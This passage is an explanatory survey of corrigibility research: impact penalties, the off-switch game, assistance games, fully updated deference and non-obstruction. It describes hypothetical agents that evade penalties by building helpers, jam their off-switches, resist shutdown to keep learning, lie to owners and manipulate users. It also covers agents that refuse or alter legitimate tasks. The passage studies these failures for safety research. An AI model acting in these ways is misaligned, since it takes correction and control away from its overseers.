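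If shutdown is certain, any $\lambda$ above 1 is enough to make the robot leave the switch alone. If shutdown is very unlikely, $\lambda$ has to be almost 10. At a $\lambda$ of 3, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it thinks the chance of shutdown is above 78%. This happens because the scaling term is larger when the robot expects to keep running, which shrinks the penalty. Designers could move this threshold by changing the scale, but they would have to notice the problem first.

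The penalty doesn't make an agent honest either. Suppose the robot has been painting vases the wrong colour and nobody will notice unless it reports the mistake. If a report would lead the owners to switch it off, reporting reduces what the robot can achieve, so AUP penalises the report. AUP also penalises a lie that stops the owners from pressing the switch when they otherwise would have, but it doesn't penalise a lie that leaves the robot's abilities unchanged.

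### Building a helper

In two posts from 2020, Armstrong showed how an agent can get around AUP's penalty by building a second agent. In the first, *Appendix*, a robot has to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way would let it teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. Its auxiliary goal is to press a red button that it can reach only by teleporting, so how well it can achieve that goal depends on its distance from the nearest alcove. The robot starts two moves from an alcove and, if the penalty is large enough, zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two moves from one.

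The robot can instead build a second robot from parts lying nearby. It stays two moves from an alcove while building, so it incurs no penalty. Afterwards it does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline. The second robot walks into an alcove, teleports to the blue button and earns the first robot its reward. The first robot does better this way if walking to the button would take three turns longer than building the second robot.

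The second post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, extends the argument to other designs. The first agent programs its helper to do whatever the first agent wants done, unless the first agent pursues an auxiliary goal. In that case, the helper assists or hinders the first agent just enough to keep the first agent's measured ability constant. More generally, the penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so an agent can avoid it by restricting its future actions.

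Rollouts limit this loophole but don't close it. If the rollouts assume inaction and the first agent really does nothing, the helper can't distinguish the imagined future from the real one, so it has to keep preserving the first agent's measured ability. Armstrong argues that the situation then resembles the inaction baseline, under which the helper follows a weaker rule than the first agent. The first agent must not gain the *power* to change how well the auxiliary goals are met, but the helper may have that power as long as it doesn't use it.

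To add the helper's abilities to the penalty, designers would need to define a helper, and Armstrong points out that a helper need not be an agent. A boulder rolling towards the blue button would have the same effect, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it chose another goal.

The agent does have to give up some control over the helper it builds, because the power of a helper that followed its orders would count as the agent's own. But if the penalty also counts losses of ability, an agent that gives away its legs needs a helper that will still carry out its orders. The helper must therefore obey just enough to keep the agent's measured ability where it was. Armstrong acknowledges that a large set of auxiliary goals would impose many such constraints, but expects a highly intelligent agent to satisfy them. The helper also needs only to bring the penalty below what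 the agent would otherwise incur, not to zero.

With an off-switch, this means the owners could switch off the first robot without resistance while its helper carried on with the job. Soares and colleagues had required that an agent build others only insofar as they also obey the button, and AUP doesn't enforce this. The more general trick might not need a helper. A robot facing shutdown could jam its switch and lock its controls so that it could only make widgets. It would then be no more able to stack pallets than if it were off, so AUP would detect no change using an auxiliary goal about pallets, though it would using a goal that rewarded being on.

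In a comment on the first post, Turner agreed that an agent can make its measured power diverge from its real power, and called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. Turner thought it was probably a design flaw and that it should be possible to define an agent's own power soundly. One proposed repair was to replace the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task and penalise the agent for becoming better able to do it. A helper that held this ability down would defeat its own purpose. But an agent could still avoid the penalty by timing the helper's construction so that its measured ability is the same whether it continues building or pauses for a turn. Another researcher objected that the new version could no longer prevent ordinary side effects, as AUP was originally meant to do.

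At most, AUP's penalty can remove an agent's incentive to block a shutdown it foresees, provided that $\lambda$ is high enough and the auxiliary goals still track what the agent can do. Even then, switching the agent off may not stop what it has already built. Turner does not claim in his 2022 dissertation to have a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

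## When uncertainty about values makes an agent defer, and when it stops

An impact penalty can discourage an agent from blocking its own shutdown, because staying on changes what the agent can achieve. An agent that is trying to do what a person wants, but is uncertain what that is, has a different reason to allow shutdown, because the person's decision to switch it off is useful information about what they want.

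### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this with a robot, a human and one proposed action. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what the action is worth. The robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If $U$ is the action's value to the human, the payoffs are:

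| Robot's choice | If the human would switch it off | If the human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | $U$ |

A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of $U$ and 0. Acting yields $U$ and switching off yields 0, so neither can do better than waiting. The same holds when the robot averages over its beliefs about $U$:

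$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The gap between the two sides is the robot's incentive to defer, $\Delta$. It works out as

$$\Delta=\min\bigl\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\bigr\}.$$

The first term is the gain from waiting instead of switching off, and the second is the harm avoided by waiting instead of acting at once. If the action could be either good or bad, both terms are positive, so waiting is strictly best.

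Suppose the widget robot wants to throw out a shelf of old paint. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the paint is rubbish, in which case clearing the shelf is worth 10 to the owner. Otherwise the owner still needs the paint, and throwing it out is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the owner stops the robot if the paint is still needed, so $\Delta$, the gain from waiting, is 4. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the paint is rubbish, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, and $\Delta$ falls to 0.2. A robot that is completely sure is indifferent between acting and waiting.

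The robot waits because the owner's choice depends on what the action is worth. If lightning were equally likely to disable the robot whether the action was good or bad, waiting for lightning would never be better than both acting and switching off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly treats a human's attempt to intervene as a credible signal. It adds that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences would probably care whether it had tried to evade an order that expresses them.

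The robot in the off-switch game defers to get a better outcome, and deferring doesn't limit how much it changes the world. In an earlier example, action A was equally likely to be worth 1,010 or −990, and an agent with a capped goal and an impact penalty refused to take it. The robot in the off-switch game would propose A, because waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 505, and would carry it out if the human agreed.

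### When the human makes mistakes

People don't always know when to press an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

Suppose the paint robot's owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the paint is rubbish or not. When the robot is 80% sure that it is rubbish, waiting is worth

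$$8(1-e)-4e=8-12e,$$

which is more than the 4 it gets from acting at once only if $e$ is below one third. When the robot is 99% sure, waiting is worth $9.9-10.1e$ and acting is worth 9.7, so it stops deferring once the owner errs more than about 2% of the time. The owner has not become any less reliable, but the robot has less to learn from asking.

The paper uses a more realistic kind of error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. The human allows an action worth $U$ with probability

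$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choice responds to $U$. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled its best guess at random.

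Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where deference ends under these assumptions. The robot waits only if

$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Suppose a robot is considering an action with an expected value of 4, and the human has a $\beta$ of 2, which means they would wrongly allow an action worth −4 about 12% of the time. The robot defers if the standard deviation of its estimate of the action's value is at least 4. If further evidence halves the standard deviation to 2, the robot defers only for actions with an expected value between −1 and 1, so it takes this one without asking.

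Agrawal and colleagues also found that robots that would each defer on their own may not defer as a group. The group will also defer if the value of the robots' combined actions is the sum of their separate values, but otherwise it may not. For example, one robot's action could be worth much more once another robot has acted, which might raise the action's expected value above the threshold.

Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between too little uncertainty, which gives the robot a reason to ignore an irrational human, and too much,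 which makes it too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result for a robot that learns preferences from what the human communicates. When the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it might not.

An agent is sometimes right to stop deferring, as in the case of the car with the toddler. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues on robots that serve imperfectly rational people. A robot that acts on a person's underlying preferences can produce better results than one that follows every instruction, but only if it models those preferences well.

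### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot share one reward function, but only the human knows it. The robot learns about the reward from what the human does, and helps while still learning. For example, it might watch someone cook, infer that they are making soup, and start chopping onions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* shows how to turn the shutdown problem into a special case of an assistance game by attaching a shutdown instruction to each act.

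For a long time, these games were too hard to solve at scale. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites AssistanceZero (Laidlaw et al., 2025) as the first scalable method. AssistanceZero assisted effectively in Minecraft, in a setting with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

The result that the robot always defers to a rational human depends on the game having a single round. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, consider a game of 100 rounds with two actions, one worth −1 per round and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut down. In a single-round game, the robot would obey. With 99 rounds left, it can do better by staying on and proposing the other action, so it ignores the order but doesn't take the rejected action.

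They found a simple repair, which is to let the human also answer "wait", meaning "don't do that, but stay on". The robot can then infer from an order to shut down that no other proposal is worth making either, so it has no reason to disobey. But longer games also involve longer plans, which people judge less accurately, and their errors make the robot defer less. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but this takes up the human's attention. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be almost useless, so a robot that considers the demand on the human's attention will sometimes act without permission.

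Freedman and Gleave conclude that small, reasonable changes to the assumptions can break the guarantee. They also point out that their disobedient robots mostly paused or looked for more information, which might still prevent a catastrophe. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, but some mistakes remove the robot's reason to obey it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied a robot that decides whether to follow a human's recommendations. A risky option is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows the risky option's value. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, making it score the −50 outcome as 54.

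The faulty robot takes the risky course whatever the human recommends. It can learn from the human which of two cases it is in, but it scores the risky course as 2 in one case and 54 in the other, and both are better than 1. The risky course does real damage in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No game can yield more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the robot ignores that too.

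A wrong prior has the same effect. Suppose the owner tells the paint robot to stop, and the robot knows that the owner gives the wrong order 1% of the time. If the robot initially thought there was a 20% chance that the owner needed the paint, the order raises this to 96% and the robot stops. If its designers mistakenly set the starting chance at 0.1%, the order raises it only to 9%. Clearing the shelf still seems worth about 7.3, so the robot carries on.

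Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot obey for a set period and begin using its own judgement only if its model had predicted the human's orders accurately. Carey answered that a robot with certain faults would still pass this test. A robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action will predict the human's choice perfectly, but may then perform the bad action every time.

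Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order worked better. The human could recommend the safe course and shut down any robot that did something else, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot avoided the situation in which the order applied when it could. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward made even a correctly programmed robot shut down instead of working. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received was unreliable, because the robot avoided the button whenever doing so brought even a slight benefit.

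Carey concludes that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the designers having got the prior, the reward function and everything else right, since it is meant to work when other safeguards have failed. He recommends a small module that can override the rest of the system and whose code people can verify. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it. He thinks this could be described within an assistance game but does not provide a design.

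### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that a robot may stop deferring even when its beliefs are correct and the human is rational. In their example, an AI assistant has code to delete some files. The code is either legacy or modern, and the user's operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, with all four combinations equally likely. The assistant sees only the type of code, and the user sees only the version. Running the code has these payoffs:

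| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the user knows that any question is about modern code, and still refuses only on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused if they couldn't tell the two types of code apart.

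An assistant can follow an optimal policy by always deferring if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asked when the user could see only the first digit of the version number. When the user could see the whole number, the assistant's best policy was to run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rose from 1 to 4/3.

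Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the expected payoff. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can change its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the shared payoff may not include everything the human cares about, so a policy that maximises it by avoiding shutdown could be bad for the human.

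### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati designed a system in which deference doesn't rely on uncertainty about values. At each step, an existing AI agent proposes an action. A control layer chooses whether to *play* (let the agent act) or *ask*, while a human chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the control layer asks and the human oversees.

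They proved that, under certain conditions on the rewards, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking in a given situation, the human does not lose. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, and the result then follows almost immediately. In their experiments, the shared reward consisted of a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

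One test used a version of Lavaland in which the agent had learned its route before the lava appeared. The simulated human knew only which moves would avoid lava and picked among them at random. After training, the agent reached its goal without touching lava and asked the human at 28% of steps, down from about half.

Another test used 144 scenarios in which assistants with tools received unclear instructions, such as to place a trade without being told the amount. A language model with 30 billion parameters learned to ask at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. A second language model played the human, so the test doesn't show how real overseers would behave. The method also requires someone to specify which actions are unsafe, but the off-switch game was meant to help with harms that designers can't specify.

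### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown long before its uncertainty is gone, because it can foresee what it will learn.

In Arbital's example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely to be the true one: $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$. No single outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The AI believes that its programmers know the right one, or at least act as if they do. It starts to favour $U_1$ and pursues it, then sees them move towards the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and that $U_2$ and $U_3$ each have a probability of one half. It could

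- continue with $U_1$;
- switch to $U_2$;
- switch to $U_3$;
- maximise the average of $U_2$ and $U_3$;
- shut down and leave people to pursue what they value.

Let $u$ be the best outcome the AI can achieve for the average, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be what people would achieve if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were true. The AI prefers shutdown to the compromise if

$$\tfrac12U_2(u)+\tfrac12U_3(u)\;<\;\tfrac12U_2(v_2)+\tfrac12U_3(v_3).$$

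Suppose the AI's best compromise scores 50 under each candidate utility function. People are less capable but know what they are aiming for, and would score 70 under the true function, so the AI shuts down willingly. This deference depends on the candidates being hard to satisfy together. If $U_2$ counts paperclips and $U_3$ counts staples, a universe with half of each probably beats anything people would do, so the AI doesn't defer.

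Arbital then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids being shut down, gathers as much evidence as it can about which utility function is true, and maximises the resulting estimate. If it expects to identify the true function and score 95, this beats the 70 it expects from people if it shuts down. Shutdown was attractive because the AI believed that people's behaviour reveals the true utility function, but the same belief gives it a reason to keep running and study them.

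Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in their conclusion. In their game, the robot's only source of information is the human's choice about the switch. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide. For example, if the paint robot's owner errs 10% of the time, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6.8, while locking the switch and watching whether the owner uses the paint is worth up to 8.

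Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the true utility by observation. But then the AI has no reason to think that people will pursue the true utility after it shuts down, so it has no reason to defer to them. As explained earlier, if some uncertainty can never be resolved, the AI eventually treats the average of the remaining candidates as its goal. An AI that can predict this goal has a reason to protect it now by stopping its designers from changing how it learns about values, since a change would lead it to a different goal.

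Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an uncertain agent would resist correction of this kind. They imagined an agent designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to control it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. If the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, it would still resist, because its definition of success is wrong and nothing it learns will correct that definition.

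Arbital suggests that the AI would need to believe its reasoning about values may be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence. Most decision methods don't allow this, because an agent that notices an error corrects it and trusts the new answer. The closest parallel Arbital offers is Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Whether any solution to the puzzle would help with shutdown is an open question.

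### Is this a problem with uncertainty itself?

One alignment researcher argued that fully updated deference is a weak objection to value uncertainty. In Arbital's example, the AI assigns zero probability to the utility function that describes what people really want. If the true utility function is on its list and its beliefs are accurate, an AI that refuses to shut down is right that shutting down would be worse for people. If its beliefs are wrong, the problem is in its prior or its reasoning, and such problems threaten almost any approach to alignment. The researcher did think accurate beliefs might be hard to secure in practice, because developers tend to select systems more for acting effectively than for judging their own uncertainty accurately.

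Another researcher accepted much of this but thought it missed why people wanted corrigibility. Many people working on the problem expect the prior to be wrong, or the available evidence to be too limited to identify human values. They hoped corrigibility would mean they didn't have to specify value learning correctly. Uncertainty about utilities doesn't remove that requirement, because designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer once the evidence is in.

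The same researcher saw two possible reasons for optimism. The point at which an AI has learned all it can may be far off, or research on human decision-making may improve quickly enough to keep value learning adequate as AI advances. Uncertainty could then be a useful stopgap. But uncertainty probably wouldn't prevent the most extreme failures, since an AI doesn't need to resolve subtle uncertainty to know that people don't want it to kill them.

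Gleave, commenting on the post with Freedman, also traced the problem to wrong beliefs. An AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream won't change its mind when you ask for chocolate, because it can attribute the request to a quirk that stops you from admitting what you like. Gleave doubted that strict corrigibility was achievable or even desirable, and preferred a robot that asks only when it is really unsure, which requires its uncertainty to be well calibrated. Others have proposed designs that reward deference directly, so that it doesn't disappear as the agent learns.

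## Why low impact and corrigibility are different properties

Low impact is about how much an agent changes the world, and corrigibility is about whether people can correct it. An agent can have both properties, only one, or neither. For example, a robot that defers to people can still carry out a drastic plan if they approve it, and a robot with an impact penalty can still disable its off switch.

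| | People can correct it | People can't correct it |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes little** | A widget robot that works carefully and stops when told | An AI that hides and pays back the energy it used |
| **Changes a lot** | An AI that hurts one random person a day but never resists shutdown | An AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips |

### Checking the mixed cases

Turner gives the example of a hidden AI that returns the small amount of energy it uses and destroys itself once people have built a friendly AI. By Armstrong and Levinstein's measure it has almost no impact, because the world with it is nearly the same as the world without it. But operators who wanted to change it couldn't find it, so it isn't corrigible by Soares and colleagues' definition.

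AUP penalises an AI for staying on when people would otherwise have switched it off, because it counts the ability the AI gains by staying on as impact. Designs that penalise only losses don't penalise this gain, as the Correction test showed.

An agent that does useful work can also have low impact without being corrigible, so the point doesn't depend on counting the hidden AI, which does no useful work, as a low-impact agent. Suppose the widget robot, whose careful work had an impact of 0.02, has also welded a cover over its off switch. It makes the same widgets, the floor is just as clean, and the workers are just as comfortable. Its measured impact is still 0.02 unless the set of utility functions includes one that values the owners' control over the robot. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed removing functions that depend directly on whether the AI is on, which might remove that one too.

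Turner also gives the example of an AI that hurts someone every day. He counts it as corrigible because it doesn't prevent anyone from modifying it or shutting it off. If people take a month to trace the injuries to the AI, about 30 people are hurt, and a utility function that subtracts one for each victim falls by about 30.

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Corrigibility thoughts I* suggested that a perfectly corrigible agent with a glaring flaw might kill its operators before they could correct it, because this served some other goal. That agent isn't corrigible under the definition of Soares and colleagues, since it destroys the programmers' ability to correct it, whatever its reason. An agent that killed only other people could still meet their conditions.

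An agent can also cause harm by obeying. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe how a language model should behave if its only goal is to keep its *principal*, the person it answers to, in control. In one example, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. They class this as a failure of corrigibility because the agent is serving some purpose other than the principal's control. They say the same of an agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. If the principal ordered a corrigible agent of this kind to drain a reservoir, it would presumably ask whether the principal meant it, and then do it.

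A low-impact agent might refuse a task. Suppose draining a reservoir earns the maximum task score of 1 and has an impact of 0.9. An agent with a penalty weight of 2 scores the plan at 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and does nothing. This refusal doesn't make the agent incorrigible in the sense of Soares and colleagues, because their definition covers attempts to alter the agent or shut it down, and the agent could still let people switch it off.

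*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a design that accepts correction but does not limit impact. It scores each action by how well that action would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected every update, so the agent gains nothing by resisting one. In simple navigation puzzles and in tests with language models that write code, the agents accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came. But if the original goal were the widget count, the robot would still have a reason to flood the floor with paint. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses separate utility functions for deference and low impact.

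### Obeying is not enough

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, examined what an agent needs besides obedience. In their model, the AI acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI then decides how to respond. The person's utility is 0 at some neutral level. The AI is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- It is *obedient*, meaning that it shuts down properly, along with any helpers it has built, whenever the person asks.
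- It *ensures vigilance*, meaning that the person asks for shutdown whenever they would expect to be better off with the AI off, given what they know.
- It is *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down leaves the person with an expected utility of at least 0.

If $U$ is the person's utility and $U_{\text{off}}$ is their utility if the AI shuts down, these conditions guarantee that

$$\mathbb{E}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}]\;\ge\;0.$$

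The first inequality follows from vigilance and obedience: the person asks the AI to shut down whenever leaving it on would be worse, and the AI does so. The second inequality is the caution condition.

Caution is meant to prevent an AI from making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI takes over a city's water supply and dismantles the old controls. Leaving the AI on is now worth −5 to the residents, and shutting it down −30. They would be right to leave it on, and it would obey if they asked it to stop, but they are worse off than if they had never built it.

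The AI that hurts someone every day also fails this condition, because even if people shut it down after the first injury, it has already hurt one person. The same behavior makes it corrigible under Turner's definition but not shutdown instructable under Carey and Everitt's.

Caution is the part of their definition closest to low impact, because it limits the harm an agent can do before anyone corrects it. But it doesn't limit change in general, so an AI that cured every disease could be cautious and still have an enormous impact. Whether an agent is cautious also depends on the person's utility function, which impact measures were meant to avoid specifying.

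### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed in 2020 that people want corrigibility for the sake of a more basic property, *non-obstruction*. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if switching it on leaves people no less able to achieve any of them. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of goals and $\text{pol}(P)$ the plan that people would actually follow if their goal were $P$. The condition is

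$$V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi_{\text{AI}})\;\ge\;V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi_{\text{AI}})\qquad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal{G},$$

where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the AI's policy and $V_P$ is how much of goal $P$ people can expect to achieve. AUP's formula compares what the *agent* could achieve after different actions, while this one compares what *people* could achieve with the AI on and off.

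In Turner's example, people who leave an AI off can choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses for them, and it can also provide pancakes. An AI that always provides pancakes suits people who like pancakes best but obstructs everyone who prefers donuts or dogs. Reprogramming it to provide dogs would only change whom it obstructs. People can plan according to their own goals, but the AI has a single policy that can't depend directly on a goal it doesn't know. It can therefore avoid obstructing many different goals by leaving people some control over what happens.

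Turner pictures this as a graph with possible goals on the horizontal axis and people's ability to achieve them on the vertical axis. The table gives illustrative values for this ability for four goals.

| People's goal | AI off | Paperclip maximiser | AI that helps people, mostly with blue paint | Hidden AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | 50 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Human values | 60 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
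| Painting things blue | 50 | 0 | 95 | 50 |
| Torture | 50 | 0 | 5 | 50 |

The line is nearly flat when the AI is off, because people can make some progress towards most goals. The paperclip maximiser produces a spike at one goal and a drop at all the others. Designers who don't know exactly what people want are unlikely to put the spike at the right goal. The third AI is non-obstructive for every goal in the table except torture, and most people would be happy with that exception.

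Turner sees corrigibility and low impact as two ways to keep an AI from making people much less able to achieve their goals. A corrigible AI lets people step in when it starts to reduce their ability to achieve the goal they actually have. A low-impact AI tries not to reduce their ability to achieve any goal by much, since its designers don't know which goal matters. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) does this indirectly, by preserving the agent's own abilities in the hope that this will also preserve people's.

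He thinks that an AI that is corrigible enough with respect to a set of goals will usually be non-obstructive for them as well. If turning it on forced people to lose a great deal, it would not be corrigible enough. The exception is an AI that never resists correction but acts too fast for anyone to correct it. For example, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content recommender, total value starts at 16, peaks at 20, and falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement are at 7 and diversity and well-being are at 1. Operators who intervene before that point are better off than at the start, but if the system reaches its final state before they can react, they are worse off, even if it would have stopped when told to.

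Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that corrigibility usually achieves more than non-obstruction if a system is slow enough. People can then keep correcting it until it actively helps them, just as the recommender's operators could stop it at 20. Turner thought some version of this was true but might depend on how intelligent the people were and what goals they had.

Turner denies that non-obstruction implies corrigibility. The hidden AI, for example, leaves people as capable as before, but nobody can correct it. He also imagines an AI that greatly increases people's ability to pursue almost any goal, lets them decide their own future, and can't be corrected. He would find it odd to call this AI "incorrigible", although it literally is. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) explores the related idea of making human power the AI's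 objective, and cautiously suggests that this might be safer than giving it a utility function to pursue directly. Turner still recommends building AIs that people can correct, because designers can rarely be sure in advance that an AI will leave people better able to pursue their goals.

Non-obstruction also gives a way to identify harmful manipulation. If you ask an AI which shoes to buy and would end up buying blue ones no matter what you originally wanted, it has obstructed most of the preferences you might have had.

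### Does non-obstruction require obedience?

Carey and Everitt proved that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change to the person's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant. This seems at first to contradict the hidden AI example, because that AI ignores requests to shut down and so must be obstructive under at least one such change.

Disobedience by an AI does obstruct someone, but only someone with unusual priorities. Part of the proof involves a person who considers disobedience itself arbitrarily bad. Turner excludes goals he considers silly, such as the goal that nobody ever activate an AI, because every AI obstructs it. Whether non-obstruction requires obedience therefore depends partly on whether the set of goals includes being obeyed.

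An AI can do what people currently want without leaving them in control if what they want changes. Carey and Everitt give an example in which a chatbot's user is equally likely to value further conversation at 1 or at −1, and shutdown is worth 0. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate the user and obeys their request is worth 1/2 on average. A second chatbot manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It therefore keeps talking only when the user values further conversation, and is also worth 1/2 on average. But if the user instead just wants the chatbot to do as they say, the second chatbot scores −1, which is worse than shutdown.

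The two versions of non-obstruction also use different baselines. Turner compares activating the AI with never activating it, while Carey and Everitt compare what happens when it acts with what would happen if it shut down after its first decision. The AI that took over the city's water supply passes Carey and Everitt's comparison because −5 is better than −30, but it fails Turner's because −5 is worse than the 0 the city had before.

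Turner's baseline also has problems. An AI that kills everyone doesn't count as obstructive under this baseline if another AI was about to destroy the world anyway. Like Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, it may show little difference if people would respond to a failed start by switching on a similar AI.

One critic objected that strict non-obstruction can forbid useful advice. Suppose people don't know whether their goal is P or Q, and their current plan is the best possible for Q but only 40% as good as the best plan for P. The AI knows another plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Suggesting it would slightly reduce what people achieve if their goal turns out to be Q, so a strictly non-obstructive AI can't suggest it. Turner proposed allowing a small loss, and the critic agreed that a margin of about 2% would cover the likely cases. Turner also stressed that non-obstruction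 is meant as a way to think about an AI's effects, not as a rule for the AI to follow.

### Why a preference for flexibility is not enough

Non-obstruction protects the goals in a chosen set. A simpler idea is for the agent to keep its options open without specifying which goals those options serve. Armstrong argued in *Corrigibility thoughts I* that this fails.

He began with the requirement that a corrigible agent build only corrigible helpers. Suppose an AI maximises paperclips, but its operators may later change it to maximise staples. It could buy shares in General Paperclips that it can never sell, or shares that it can later exchange for shares in Staples United. Handing its investments to a second AI that will always want paperclips has the same effect as buying the shares it can't sell, and handing them to an AI that people can switch to staples has the same effect as buying the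 exchangeable shares. A rule about helpers must therefore also cover ordinary decisions that close off future choices.

Armstrong then compared four options. "Or" marks a choice that the AI has left open.

| Option | Result | Paperclip utility | Staple utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Permanent investment in General Paperclips | 100 | 0 |
| B | Investment that the AI can later switch | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
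| C | A few more paperclip shares, with Staples United and most of the world destroyed | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D | A similar disaster that leaves a choice open | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

Suppose the operators are almost certain to switch the AI to staples. B is then by far the best option, because it will lead to a staple utility of 100. But an AI that cares only about paperclips prefers C or D, which offer a paperclip utility of 101 instead of 100. If it also preferred flexibility, it would choose D, because the staple utilities available there are 1,000 points apart, compared with 100 in B, even though all of those in D are terrible.

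Armstrong concluded that the AI must give staples some weight from the beginning. A very small weight is enough to prevent the disaster. If the AI gives staples a weight of $w$ and paperclips $1-w$, it prefers A to C when

$$100(1-w)\;>\;101(1-w)-1{,}000{,}000\,w,$$

which holds for any $w$ above about one in a million. The same weight rules out D, which offers nothing better than C while the AI pursues paperclips and does worse than A if it switches to staples.

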